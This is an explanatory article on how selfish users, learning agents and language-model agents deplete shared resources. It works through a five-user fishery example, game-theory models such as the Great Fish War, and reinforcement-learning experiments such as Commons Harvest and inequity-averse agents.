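# How reinforcement-learning and language-model agents deplete shared resources

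## When does separate self-interest exhaust a shared resource?

A common-pool resource is one where it is hard to keep users out and whatever one user takes is lost to the others. Fishing grounds, pastures and groundwater are the usual examples. Economists have asked since the 1950s why people who depend on such a resource so often deplete it. Computer scientists later extended the question to software, and in 1993 Turner argued that artificial agents sharing a limited resource could run into the same problem. Researchers have since built simulated fisheries and pastures and had AI agents harvest from them. The earlier agents used reinforcement learning, adjusting their behaviour by trial and error to earn more of a numerical reward. More recent ones run on large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. In many of these experiments, the agents harvest faster than the resource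 regrows and end up with much less than they would have if they had shown restraint.

Much of the explanation applies to any group of users who each look after their own harvest, whether they are people or AI agents. An example of five people fishing in one lake is enough to work out most of it.

*Sustainability and Common-Pool Resources* classifies goods by how hard it is to exclude people and by "subtractability", the degree to which one person's use leaves less for the next. Subtractability is low for a club, where one member's use barely affects another's, and high for a private good, which is unavailable to others once somebody has it. A pasture with few animals works like a public good because each herder barely affects the others, but it becomes a common-pool resource as the herds grow.

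### Five users and one lake

Suppose a lake holds at most 100 tons of fish and five users fish it once a month. The fish in the lake at any time are the stock. After each harvest, regrowth doubles the remaining stock, up to the 100-ton limit. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses the same rule for the fishery in GovSim, its simulation for groups of language models.

The sustainability threshold is the largest total harvest that leaves the stock no smaller at the start of the next round. In this lake it is half the stock. From 100 tons the users can take 50, and the remaining 50 double to 100. If each takes 10 tons a month, each has 120 tons after a year and the group has 600. If they take everything in the first month, each has 20 tons and the stock is gone. In its simplest form, collapse means that the stock is too small to regrow and harvesting ends.

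If one user takes 11 tons while the other four take 10 each, the group takes 51, the remaining 49 double to 98, and the lake is 2 tons short of 100. To bring it back to 100, the group must take 48 tons the next month instead of 50. If the five share that cut equally, each gives up 0.4 tons. The user who took the extra ton is then ahead by 0.6 tons, the other four are behind by 0.4 tons each, and the group has lost 1 ton.

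However many others cheat, a user who takes an extra ton gains 1 ton and loses 0.4. But if all five users take 11 tons, the stock recovers only to 90, repairing it takes 10 tons, and each user ends up 1 ton worse off than if nobody had cheated. Economists call this a social dilemma, a situation in which each participant gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does.

Whether a user gains by overfishing depends on how many users share the resource. Each ton taken beyond the threshold leaves two fewer tons the next month, and n users who share that loss equally each bear 2/n tons. A lone owner bears both tons and has no reason to overfish. With two users, one who takes an extra ton also loses one ton and breaks even. With three or more, the user loses less than the extra ton and gains overall.

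All this assumes that the group repairs the damage. If everyone goes back to taking 10 tons, the shortfall doubles every month, from 2 tons to 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. By the seventh month the lake holds 36 tons and the users want 50, so the fishing ends. They have caught 337 tons instead of a possible 600, because the group took one extra ton in the first month and nobody took less afterwards.

### Restraint needs company

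Besides the temptation to cheat a little, a user has a reason to overfish when it expects the others to take all they can. Suppose the other four take 20 tons each, leaving 20 in the lake. If the fifth leaves those 20 tons, they double to 40. But when all five take as much as they can the next month, an equal share is only 8 tons, and the other four get the remaining 32. The fifth user does better by taking the 20 tons now.

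Universal grabbing is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no user can do better by changing policy alone. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions from what it observes. Restraint can also be an equilibrium if the users have the right policies. Suppose each user follows the rule "take 10 tons if the stock stands at 100, and otherwise take everything I can". A user who cheats can get at most the 60 tons that the other four leave in the lake, and nothing after that. Whether 60 tons now is better than 10 tons a month indefinitely depends on how much the user values later months.

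The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward one step later counts against a reward now. At δ = 0.9, ten tons next month are worth nine today, and ten tons a month forever are worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 tons today. That is more than the 60 tons the user could get by emptying the lake now, so the user keeps taking ten tons a month. At δ = 0.8 the same endless income is worth only 50 tons, so the user empties the lake. The cut-off is 5/6, or about 0.83. While the users share the catch equally, no threat can lower it, because a user who cheats has already emptied the lake and the others have nothing left to withhold. For n users the cut-off is n/(n + 1), which rises from 1/2 for a lone owner to above 0.95 for a group of twenty, so a group needs more patience than a lone owner to preserve the same lake.

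The arrangement breaks down if users know the closing date. In the final month, nobody has a reason to leave any fish. A ton left in the second-to-last month returns only 0.4 tons to the user who left it, because everyone takes what they can in the final month. Users therefore take all they can a month earlier, and the same reasoning applies to every month back to the first. Real people often don't reason that far back, and they do better as a result.

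Above the cut-off, and with no known end, the five users face a coordination problem as well as a temptation to cheat. Both grabbing and restraint are stable, so what each user should do depends on what they expect the others to do. In *The Causes and Consequences of the Commons Dilemma in Natural Resource Economics*, Runge objected to the habit of portraying the commons as a many-player prisoner's dilemma, in which the selfish move is best for each player whatever the others do. Runge argued that this simple structure obscures the complex issues that arise when choices depend on one another. The lake example supports this view, because the cheat gains 0.6 tons only if the others respond by restoring the stock. If they empty the lake instead, the cheat has given up a steady catch for one ton and a share of the remaining fish.

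In AI safety, the same problem appears as a failure of proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what an agent or its designer wants. For a lone owner, total harvest over time is a workable proxy, because taking one ton too many reduces that owner's later harvest by two tons and the total includes that loss. With five users, each user's total includes only 0.4 tons of the loss. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) describes a metric that tracks the goal up to a limit that no agent can pass alone but all of them can pass together. The lake is similar, since one user taking 11 tons stays far below the threshold of 50, but five such users exceed it. Manheim classifies overfishing as "accidental steering", in which several agents alter a system in ways that at least one of them did not anticipate. The passage on fishing also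 uses the phrase "coordination failure", which is Manheim's separate category for agents that clash despite potentially compatible goals. Accidental steering fits Manheim's own example, where each fleet sees only the fish in its own region and nobody sees the total. It fits the lake less well, because the five users know the stock and the regrowth rule and may overfish knowingly.

### Open pastures and governed ones

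The economic argument goes back to H. Scott Gordon's 1954 article on fisheries, *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*. As long as a boat earns more than it costs to run, another boat joins, and each new boat lowers the catch of those already there. Suppose a boat costs 10 a day to run and brings in fish worth 30 minus the number of boats on the water. Ten boats each make a profit of 10, for a total surplus of 100. But an eleventh boat would still make a profit, so boats keep joining until there are twenty, when each only covers its costs and the surplus is zero. In Gordon's account, open access eliminates this surplus even if the fish do not disappear.

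Garrett Hardin gave the problem its name in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, published in *Science* in 1968. He pictured a pasture open to all, where each herdsman keeps adding animals because each addition benefits him. Every herdsman reasons this way, and "freedom of the commons brings ruin to all". *On the sustainability of a common property resource* (Akao and Sorger, 2012) reprints the passage with the economist Partha Dasgupta's judgment that it would be hard to find another as short and famous with as many errors. Dasgupta objected that a herdsman who ignores the damage to others still has to pay the private cost of his cattle. If that cost rises steeply with the size of the herd, the herds stop growing before the grass is gone.

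Dasgupta, Mitra and Sorger (2018) later developed this idea into a full model in *Harvesting the Commons*. In their model, an unmanaged commons survives when the population is small relative to the cost of harvesting. The five-user lake lacks this protection because catching fish costs its users nothing.

Akao and Sorger draw a second distinction, which Hardin blurs, between open-access resources, which newcomers keep entering as long as there is profit to be had, and common-property resources, which have a fixed set of users who interact repeatedly and can adjust to one another. The ruin Hardin described occurs under open access. When the users are fixed, the outcome depends on their strategies, and there is much more scope to avoid ruin.

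Separate self-interest often exhausts a shared resource, but some communities have avoided this. Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes communities that sustained shared resources through mutual monitoring, penalties that started small and rose with repeated offences, and rules at several levels of organisation. Feeny and colleagues (1990) reviewed the twenty-two years since Hardin's article and concluded that private, state and communal ownership can all work, and that a better theory would have to include institutions and culture. For the experiments on AI agents, an institution is a rule or arrangement, such as a quota or a fine, that constrains or rewards users' choices. *The Drama of the Commons* (2002), a volume from the US National Academies, described three decades of field research as a mixed record in which some histories match Hardin's tragedy, some end happily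 and many fall in between.

This evidence counts against Hardin's "all". It does not refute the arithmetic of the extra ton, because the villages that succeeded had changed the payoffs: taking an extra ton was likely to be noticed and to leave whoever took it worse off. An experiment that puts agents in a commons with no rules and no way to make any therefore tests the least favourable case.

### The Great Fish War

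Levhari and Mirman (1980), in *The Great Fish War*, worked out exactly how much selfish users overharvest in one special case, assuming they choose sensibly and plan ahead. International disputes over fishing rights at the time prompted the work. Amir and Nannerup (2000), in *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction*, set out the model step by step.

If the users leave an amount y of the stock after fishing, the next period's stock is y raised to the power α, where α lies between 0 and 1. Stock is measured in units that make an unfished stock settle at 1. A user values a catch of c at log c, so doubling a small catch is worth as much as doubling a large one, and catching nothing has a value of minus infinity. The value of a catch is multiplied by a discount factor δ, less than 1, for each period the user has to wait for it. Each user's policy can depend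 on the current stock but not on earlier events, and each user takes the other's policy into account.

Under these assumptions everyone takes a fixed share of whatever is there, and what differs is how much the group leaves:

- A single planner, harvesting for everybody's benefit, leaves the fraction αδ of the stock.
- Two selfish users together leave αδ/(2 − αδ).
- For n users, the harvest rate that Antoniadou, Koulovatianos and Mirman (2007), in *Strategic Exploitation of a Common-Property Resource under Uncertainty*, derive implies a remainder of αδ/(n(1 − αδ) + αδ).

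The gap between the first two lines comes from the factor 1 − λ, where λ is the share of the stock that each user takes per period. A planner who leaves an extra fish gets everything it produces. When one of two selfish users leaves it, the other takes a share λ of the larger stock next period, so the fish is worth only 1 − λ as much to the user who left it. The planner leaves a fraction αδ of the stock, while the two users leave only αδ(1 − λ). Since each user takes λ, the fraction left is also 1 − 2λ. Setting the two expressions equal gives λ = (1 − αδ)/(2 − αδ), and the formula for two users follows. With n users, the other n − 1 each take λ, so the factor becomes 1 − (n − 1)λ.

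With α = 0.5, the formulas give these remainders:

| Discount factor δ | One planner | Two users | Five users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25.0% | 14.3% | 6.3% |
| 0.9 | 45.0% | 29.0% | 14.1% |
| 0.99 | 49.5% | 32.9% | 16.4% |

For this value of α, the same percentages also give the level at which the stock settles, relative to an unfished one. In the middle row, five users harvest 86% of the stock every period, but the stock is so small that their combined catch is about half of the planner's, 0.12 against 0.25 in the model's units.

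Antoniadou and colleagues show more generally that adding a user raises the total share harvested in every game of this family that has a single symmetric equilibrium with fixed harvest shares.

The stock never reaches zero in this model, however many users there are, because the growth rule lets a small remainder recover very quickly. With α = 0.5, a population fished down to 1% of its natural level is back at 10% one period later. Few real fisheries recover this fast. Amir and Nannerup also treat a stock that grows by a constant factor, which separate self-interest can exhaust. With δ = 0.9, a planner leaves 90% of the stock each period and two selfish users leave about 82%. If the remainder grows by 15% per period, the planner's stock rises by 3.5% per period, while the two users' stock falls by 6% per period towards zero. With this δ, the planner's stock grows while the two users' stock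 shrinks only if the growth rate is between roughly 11% and 22%. Both stocks shrink if growth is slower than that, and both grow if it is faster.

### What patience can and cannot do

In the table, the remainder rises with the discount factor, so patience helps. But at δ = 0.99 five users still leave only a third of what the planner leaves, and raising δ to 1 hardly changes that, because even a perfectly patient user bears only a fifth of the repair. In the lake example, the cheat who took 11 tons likewise came out 0.6 tons ahead with no discounting.

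How much patience can achieve depends on how the other users will respond, as Amir and Nannerup show. In their model, each user commits at the start to a complete schedule of catches and cannot adjust it later as the stock changes. The selfish equilibrium then matches the planner's optimum. The fish one user spares do not raise anyone else's catch, so the factor 1 − λ disappears. In the lake, if the other four users must each take exactly 10 tons a month, a user who takes 11 must make up the missing 2 tons alone and ends up 1 ton behind. Amir and Nannerup suggest that a regulator might use this by having fishers file their plans in advance and penalising departures from them. They restrict the claim to settings without uncertainty in which users affect each other only through the stock, and not, for example, through the price of fish.

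Remembering past catches can also help users avoid the fish war. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, let the users of the Levhari–Mirman fishery base their catches on past ones, so they could keep to an agreed path and return to the fish war if anyone broke it. This threat can sustain better outcomes than the fish war and, for some values of growth and patience, the optimum.

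Dutta and Sundaram (1993), in *The Tragedy of the Commons?*, showed that selfish users may not need memory either. They characterised the equilibria of games like Levhari and Mirman's in which policies respond only to the current stock, and found that these need not overexploit the resource. In one of their examples the users harvest too little. The lake suggests how a policy without memory can deter cheating. Under the rule "take 10 tons at a stock of 100, otherwise everything", a stock below 100 shows that someone has cheated, and the users then take everything. The lake is an easy case because its abrupt ceiling at 100 tons lets restraint achieve all that a planner could. In Dutta and Sundaram's games, selfish users always get lower payoffs than they would under the best joint plan, even where the stock is healthy.

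In *Markov Perfect Nash Equilibria in a Class of Resource Games*, Sorger (1998) later found infinitely many equilibria for a sufficiently productive resource. Some keep the stock arbitrarily close to the efficient level for arbitrarily long, and if there are enough users, harvesting at the maximum rate is also an equilibrium. Akao and Sorger then proved that nearly any well-behaved path of the stock, sustainable or not, is an equilibrium of some such game, provided the users are impatient enough and care about the stock itself as well as their catch. We can infer little about any particular fishery from this result, but it shows that we can't deduce the fate of a commons from its users' selfishness alone.

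Patience is necessary but not sufficient for a group to preserve a shared resource. Below a discount factor of one half, even a lone owner depletes the lake. Between one half and five sixths, a lone owner would preserve it, but five equal users cannot. Above five sixths, the five users can preserve it if each expects the others to hold back until someone cheats and then to stop holding back. Because an empty lake does not show which of these conditions failed, *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compares its language-model agents with users whose behavior is calculated for different levels of patience.

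## How do reinforcement-learning agents come to exhaust a shared resource?

The fishers in the Great Fish War know how the stock regrows and can work out their best reply to one another. A reinforcement-learning agent has neither advantage. It begins by acting at random and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned rewards. It is given no information that the resource grows back or that other agents compete for it. In 2017, researchers at the AI company DeepMind put such agents into two small video games about collecting apples. In the second game, the agents can wipe out the supply, and many later experiments on learning agents use a version of this game.

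### A learning rule with one reward in it

Both games use Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate, Q(o, a), of the discounted reward it will collect if it takes action a on observing o and then acts as well as it can. It corrects this estimate from experience. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, give the rule, which with δ for the discount factor reads:

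new Q(o, a) = Q(o, a) + η × [r + δ × max Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a)]

Here r is the reward the agent received for the action, o′ is what it observed next, and max Q(o′, a′) is its estimate for the best action available at that point. The term in brackets is the difference between the outcome and the agent's earlier estimate, and η, a small number, sets how much of that difference the agent adds to the estimate. There are too many possible screens to list in a table, so a neural network computes the estimates. This combination is called a deep Q-network. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, except when it moves at random to explore. In these experiments, the share of random moves fell from 100% to 10% during training.

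An independent learner applies this rule to its own reward and treats the other agents as part of its environment. Suppose one of twelve agents eats an apple that would have led to ten more. The update uses r = 1. The loss of the ten apples lowers the agent's later rewards, but only by the number it would have eaten itself, which is on average less than one if all twelve agents have equal chances. The rest of the loss reduces the other agents' rewards, which aren't in the formula. A user of the five-person lake also bears only a fifth of the damage, but knows about the rest and could choose to take it into account.

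The rule also assumes that an action taken in a given situation will keep having the same range of consequences. *Deception in Social Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) explains that this assumption fails when several agents learn at once, because each one's behaviour keeps changing the results the others get. Early in training, the other agents move at random, so an apple left alone will probably still be there twenty steps later. Once they have learned to head straight for apples, it will be gone. The agent may see the same picture in both cases, but waiting is worth much less in the second. Its estimates lag behind this change because it learns from stored experience. When they catch up, it takes apples sooner, which makes waiting worth less for the other agents.

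Restraint is therefore hard to discover by trial and error. When an agent happens to leave an apple alone, another agent usually eats it. To learn that restraint increases their reward, several agents would have to hold back in the same place at the same time, and nothing in the learning rule makes this happen. Leibo and colleagues describe the independence assumption as a kind of bounded rationality, because the agents never reason about one another's learning.

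### Greed and fear

In the lake, cooperation meant taking 10 tons. In a game with a thousand moves, no single step is cooperative or selfish, and Leibo and colleagues needed a definition that applies to whole courses of behaviour. They start from a game in which two players each choose once. R is the payoff to each when both cooperate and P the payoff when both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The game is a social dilemma if it meets four conditions:

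- R > P, so both do better by cooperating than by defecting.
- R > S, so cooperating together is better than cooperating alone.
- 2R > T + S, so steady cooperation is better than an even chance of being the exploiter or the victim.
- T > R, which they call greed, or P > S, which they call fear, or both.

In the lake example, a user who takes an eleventh ton while the others hold back acts out of greed, and one who empties the lake because the others are about to do so acts out of fear. The prisoner's dilemma has both motives, while Chicken (T = 4, R = 3, S = 1, P = 0) has only greed and the Stag Hunt (R = 4, T = 3, P = 1, S = 0) has only fear.

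A sequential social dilemma consists of a game played over many steps and, in place of the two choices, two separate sets of policies, one cooperating and one defecting. The game counts as a dilemma if, from at least one starting state, the long-run discounted rewards of policies drawn from the two sets satisfy the four conditions. Researchers estimate those rewards by letting trained agents play each other many times. They usually sort policies into the two sets by setting thresholds on some measured behaviour, and policies that fall between the thresholds belong to neither set. Whether a game counts as a dilemma therefore depends partly on how the researchers sort the policies.

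### Gathering

Leibo and colleagues tested the definition on two deep Q-learning agents in a game called Gathering. Eating an apple gives a reward of 1, and the apple reappears a fixed number of steps later. Each agent can fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the other agent for a set time. A hit brings no reward or penalty to either agent, so the only reason to fire is to collect apples without competition. The researchers varied how long apples took to reappear and how long a removed agent stayed out. They trained the agents for 40 million steps and counted how often the agents fired while both were in play.

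Agents became highly aggressive when apples were scarce or when a hit removed the rival for a long time. They fired less when apples were plentiful and removals were short. The researchers then played policies from the peaceful settings, as cooperators, against policies from the violent settings, as defectors. Most of the settings that met the four conditions were prisoner's dilemmas. An agent gains by removing a peaceful rival and eating all the apples. Against an aggressive rival, it also does better by being aggressive, because the two then take turns being alone with the apples.

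More patient agents were more aggressive in Gathering. Chasing and hitting a rival takes time now and brings a reward only later, so an agent with a higher discount factor has more reason to do it. In the lake, by contrast, restraint required patience. Agents with larger neural networks were also more aggressive in Gathering. The researchers attributed this to the difficulty of hitting a moving rival, which is harder to learn than picking apples. In their other game, Wolfpack, two agents earn more by hunting together, and agents with larger networks cooperated more because coordinating the hunt was the harder skill. In these games, greater capability favoured whichever behaviour was harder to learn, so it did not reliably make agents more or less cooperative.

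Gathering is a contest over access and cannot show depletion. Its apples return on schedule however greedily the agents eat.

### A commons that can die

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, removed that guarantee. In their commons game, which later papers call Harvest or Commons Harvest, twelve agents move around a grid and earn 1 for each apple. The chance per step that an eaten apple grows back depends on how many apples remain within two squares of its place:

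| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 1% |
| 3 or 4 | 5% |
| 5 or more | 10% |

A patch that loses its last apple stays empty until the map resets at the end of the 1,000-step episode. Each agent sees 20 squares ahead and 10 to either side. It can step in four directions, turn left or right, stand still, or fire a "time-out beam" five squares wide. A single hit removes another agent for 25 steps. As in Gathering, hits carry no reward or penalty, but firing takes some time that the agent could have spent picking apples.

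When many agents share a patch, each can gain more by eating the last apple than by leaving it. Suppose one apple is left, with five empty squares close enough to regrow. Each square has a 1% chance per step, so a new apple appears about every twenty steps. A lone agent could eat each new apple and always leave one standing. At the discount factor Perolat and colleagues used, 0.99 per step, those future apples are worth about five apples today, while finishing the patch yields one. Letting the patch fill up first would be worth even more. But if twelve agents are waiting at the patch with equal chances at each new apple, the future apples are worth only about 0.4 apples today to each agent. An agent then gains more by eating the last apple, even if no other agent would take it.

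Perolat and colleagues argued that no single score could describe how a group was doing, and introduced four measures:

- Efficiency is the number of apples the whole group collects per step. Studies of language models use the same word for the group's harvest as a share of the most that sustained use would have yielded.
- Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. It equals 1 if all agents collect the same amount, and 1/12 if one agent out of twelve collects everything.
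- Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their apples. A steady harvest over 1,000 steps gives about 500, and a steady harvest that ends at step 400 gives about 200.
- Peace is the average number of agents in play at any time, so it falls as agents spend more time removed by the beam.

They first tested whether an agent could learn to conserve apples when it had them to itself. On a small map where a single agent moving at random sometimes eats every apple, a lone agent learned an efficient and sustainable route, close to the best possible one. The learning rule can therefore cope with delayed harm when the agent bears all of it, so impatience alone does not explain what happened in groups. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the groups played on a larger map, designed so that several agents could easily strip it but one could not.

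### From ignorance to tragedy to conflict

Training in groups went through three phases, which Perolat and colleagues call naivety, tragedy and maturity.

For roughly the first 900 episodes, the agents harvested apples poorly, which kept the patches dense. They came across apples only by chance as they wandered, but the group still collected nearly as much as it ever would. The agents quickly stopped using the beam because it brought them no benefit, so conflict fell. They also learned to move towards the densest patches.

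From about episode 900, the agents harvested so fast that the patches had no time to recover. In a recording from this phase, every apple is gone about halfway through the episode. At the low point, the agents collected less than half as much as when they moved at random. Each agent had become better at harvesting for its own reward, and all of them earned less as a result.

Recovery began around episode 1,500. With apples scarce, agents learned that hitting a rival left more for them, and they gradually began to fire even when apples were plentiful. Peace fell steadily while efficiency and sustainability rose, eventually to slightly above their starting levels. Hits put agents in time-out, so fewer were harvesting at any moment and the patches could regrow. *Gossip Agents* (2026) attributes the sustainability to excluding competitors rather than to voluntary restraint. This takes a lot of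 firing, since the group needs a hit about every six steps to keep an average of four of its twelve agents in time-out.

Perolat and colleagues confirmed the beam's role by disabling it. Without it, agents often used up the apples before the episode ended, and sustainability settled at a considerably lower level.

The recovery also fell short of the best the group could have done. The researchers mixed agents that used the beam with agents that didn't, and plotted the average return of each type against the number of non-users, which economists call a Schelling diagram. Late in training, beam users earned more than non-users in every mix, so the only equilibrium was for every agent to fire. But the group as a whole earned most when seven agents did not fire, so the agents had eased the social dilemma over the resource by entering another over the beam.

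### Territory and who gets it

In another experiment, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents. That agent learned to guard a small part of the map and drive the others out. Inside its territory, where it had no competitors, it harvested sustainably and collected more than any other agent, while the other eleven stripped the rest of the map.

The researchers then gave all the agents the beam again and compared maps with different wall layouts. Where each region had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to defend one could take most of the rewards for a long time. Excluding other agents preserved the stock of apples, but inequality was higher on these maps than on maps with extra entrances or no inner walls. The early winner eventually lost its lead on one single-entrance map, but on another, where one region had denser apples and so faster regrowth, the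 others never caught up.

The agents in Perolat and colleagues' experiment stopped depleting the resource only because the designers had given them an easy and effective way to remove each other. Without it, they kept depleting the resource. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that learners can discover exclusion if exclusion is easy. Perolat and colleagues were more hopeful, concluding that trial and error without advanced cognition may sometimes be enough to manage a commons. They pointed out that fishing communities also divide their waters into territories.

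The agents were also very simple. Their networks had two hidden layers of 32 units and chose each action from the current view alone. They could not remember who had stripped a patch, so they could not carry out threats like those in Cave's fishery. Perolat and colleagues note that their agents cannot bargain, build consensus, think about each other's thoughts or appeal to an official, as people do. Leibo and colleagues say that their model covers only the part of cooperation that arises "by habit". Language models differ too, because they are trained on a great deal of human writing before they encounter a commons. Failures of small networks trained from scratch are therefore weak evidence about how people or language models would behave. They do show that agents can exhaust a shared resource without intending to harm one another or knowing that they share it.

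### Selfish learners in Commons Harvest

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) tests whether better learners would have avoided exhausting the resource. Melting Pot is a collection of games for groups of learning agents, and it includes three versions of Commons Harvest. The Open map has sixteen agents and no rooms. On the Closed map, apples grow in rooms that one agent can defend, and on the Partnership map, defending a room takes two agents. Apples regrow more slowly than in the original game, with a chance of at most 2.5% per step, falling to 0.1% when only one apple is nearby.

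The researchers trained three algorithms for a billion steps each, using networks with memory. Each algorithm had a selfish version and a version in which the agents shared their rewards. The table gives the average number of apples per agent per episode, with the range across the three algorithms.

| Map | Selfish learners | Reward-sharing learners | Random movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 16.1–16.3 | 51.2–65.7 | 30.0 |
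| Closed | 50.6–99.4 | 16.8–27.6 | 0.3 |
| Partnership | 19.0–21.1 | 20.1–45.3 | 0.2 |

On the Open map, selfish learners harvested about half as much as agents that moved at random, even with memory and a billion training steps. Agents that shared rewards harvested much more using the same algorithms. On the Closed map the order reversed, and selfish learners did far better because an agent that held a room faced the same problem as a sole owner.

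These averages don't measure how evenly the agents shared the apples. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) revised the collection and reduced the Open map to seven agents. It notes that agents could in principle take turns in the rooms and collect just as much with less inequality, but that the researchers had never seen agents learn this on their own. It also reports that self-interested agents trained on the Open map "do not act sustainably".

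*Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (Caftory, Zemach and colleagues, 2026) describes the three phases that Perolat and colleagues saw as the typical course of learning in this game. But the harvest does not always recover. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), the harvest of selfish agents peaked, then fell to a much lower level and stayed there, with hardly any apples left at the end of an episode. One possible reason is a difference in exploration. The original Q-learners made at least 10% of their moves at random, so each still fired about a dozen random shots per episode after learning that the beam was useless. Those shots let them notice when the beam became useful, which an agent cannot do if its learning method has let it stop firing altogether.

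In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the environment to run much faster and trained agents with PPO, a widely used method that adjusts the policy directly. On their Open map, selfish agents earned a return of 67, while agents that shared a common reward earned 420. The selfish agents left an average of 0.91 apples on the map, and the others left 23.68. Selfish agents earned only 71 on the Closed map, even though it has rooms they could defend, so agents do not always learn to exclude others when the map allows it. This may be because many of these experiments used a single network for all the agents, which makes it harder for one agent to become an owner while the rest stay outside.

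Guo and colleagues also examined which motive drives the damage. With more than two agents, fear means defectors earn more than cooperators when few others cooperate, and greed means they earn more when many do. They found fear on all three Harvest maps. An agent earned more by cooperating if everyone else cooperated, but more by defecting if some others defected. On the Open map, one defector was enough to hurt everyone badly because it ate the last apple in patch after patch. This resembles the coordination problem in the lake.

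The beam lets agents relieve pressure on the stock, but it can also give them a reason to attack a peaceful neighbour, adding greed to fear as a motive for defecting. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) measured payoffs in a two-agent version of Harvest where defecting meant both stunning the rival and stripping the apples. When both agents defected, each averaged about 0.06 per step. When only one defected, it averaged about 0.9 and its victim about −0.01, the loss coming from a small time penalty. The paper concluded that Harvest can be a prisoner's dilemma, depending on how many apples there are and how fast they regrow.

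Independent learners ignore how their behaviour changes what others learn, which may contribute to depletion alongside selfishness. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) describes agents that pursue their own interests but take this influence into account. Five copies of one such agent played the seven-agent Open map alongside two agents that harvested unsustainably. The five scored 1.63 on a scale where random movement scores 0, and none of the standard methods scored above 0.94. Results from the reward-sharing agents in Melting Pot suggest that changing agents' rewards can also fix much of the problem.

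Agents shaped by evolution instead of reward have had mixed results. In *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*, Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023) let thousands of agents live, reproduce and die on a large map that never reset. Three of their five runs collapsed. In one surviving run, some agents stayed beside a patch and ate sparingly when food was plentiful. Of fifty agents tested individually, nine adjusted how greedily they ate to the food supply in this way. Offspring appear next to their parents, so the food an agent spares may go to its own descendants. The researchers suggest that this kinship could explain the restraint, but they did not test it.

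Much stronger agents still fail in this environment. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave teams of language models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, a version with hidden rules, and every team eventually exhausted the apples.

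## Can changed motives make learning agents conserve?

An independent learner strips a shared patch because it learns only from its own reward. The simplest remedy is to add the other agents' rewards to its own, which greatly raised the harvest on Melting Pot's Open map. But each agent then gets credit for apples it did nothing to protect or produce, so it struggles to learn which of its actions helped, and some agents stop contributing. Researchers have therefore tried subtler motives, several borrowed from studies of people. Others have kept the selfish reward and changed how the agent learns. Both approaches leave the rules of the environment unchanged.

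### Envy and guilt

In laboratory games, many people give up money to avoid an unequal outcome. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, built an economic model of this tendency into learning agents. In a group of N agents, agent i has the utility

U_i = r_i − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0)

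where r_i is its own reward and both sums run over the other agents j. The α term penalises an agent for earning less than others, and the β term penalises it for earning more. Hughes and colleagues describe these as simplified models of envy and guilt.

The economic model assumes a single payout, but in a game of 1,000 steps, two agents who took turns eating apples would each be ahead at one moment and behind the next. The agents therefore compare smoothed rewards, which follow the rule e(t) = ρ × e(t − 1) + r(t), with ρ between 0 and 1. Each apple counts in full when an agent eats it, and its contribution then gradually shrinks. Every agent can see everyone's smoothed reward.

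Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with an envy weight of α = 5 and a guilt weight of β = 0.05. Suppose one of five agents has a smoothed reward of 5 and the other four have 2 each. The leader is 3 ahead of each of the others, so guilt reduces its reward by 0.05/4 × 12 = 0.15 per step. Each of the others is 3 behind one agent, so envy reduces its reward by 5/4 × 3 = 3.75 per step, far more than it could make up by eating.

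If the leader eats another apple, it gains 1, but its smoothed reward is higher by 1 on that step, 0.9 on the next, and so on, for a total of 10. The extra guilt comes to 0.5, half the value of the apple. In these games, an envious agent can reduce its envy by firing a beam at the leader. The agent loses 1 point and the leader loses 50. This takes the leader's smoothed reward from 5 to −45, and if everyone keeps earning as before, the leader stays behind the agent that fired for about 27 steps. The drop in envy is worth much more to that agent than the point it loses, even though losing the point also makes it envious of the other three agents.

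Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents in two games. In their version of Harvest, this fine replaces the time-out beam. In the other game, Cleanup, apples grow in an orchard that depends on a separate river. As waste builds up in the river, the apples grow more slowly and eventually stop growing. Each episode begins with the waste just past that point. Cleaning the river earns no reward and requires leaving the orchard, so each agent does better if it stays among the apples and lets others clean. This is free-riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint or contributions without holding back or contributing oneself.

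In Cleanup, guilt helped but envy did not. In groups of five guilty agents, two consistently cleaned large amounts of waste. In Harvest, guilt helped a little and envy helped much more, even when only one of the five agents was envious. Hughes and colleagues reported their results as learning curves, but *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) later listed final group scores. Inequity-averse agents scored 275 in Cleanup, compared with 89 for selfish agents, and 750 in Harvest, compared with 485.

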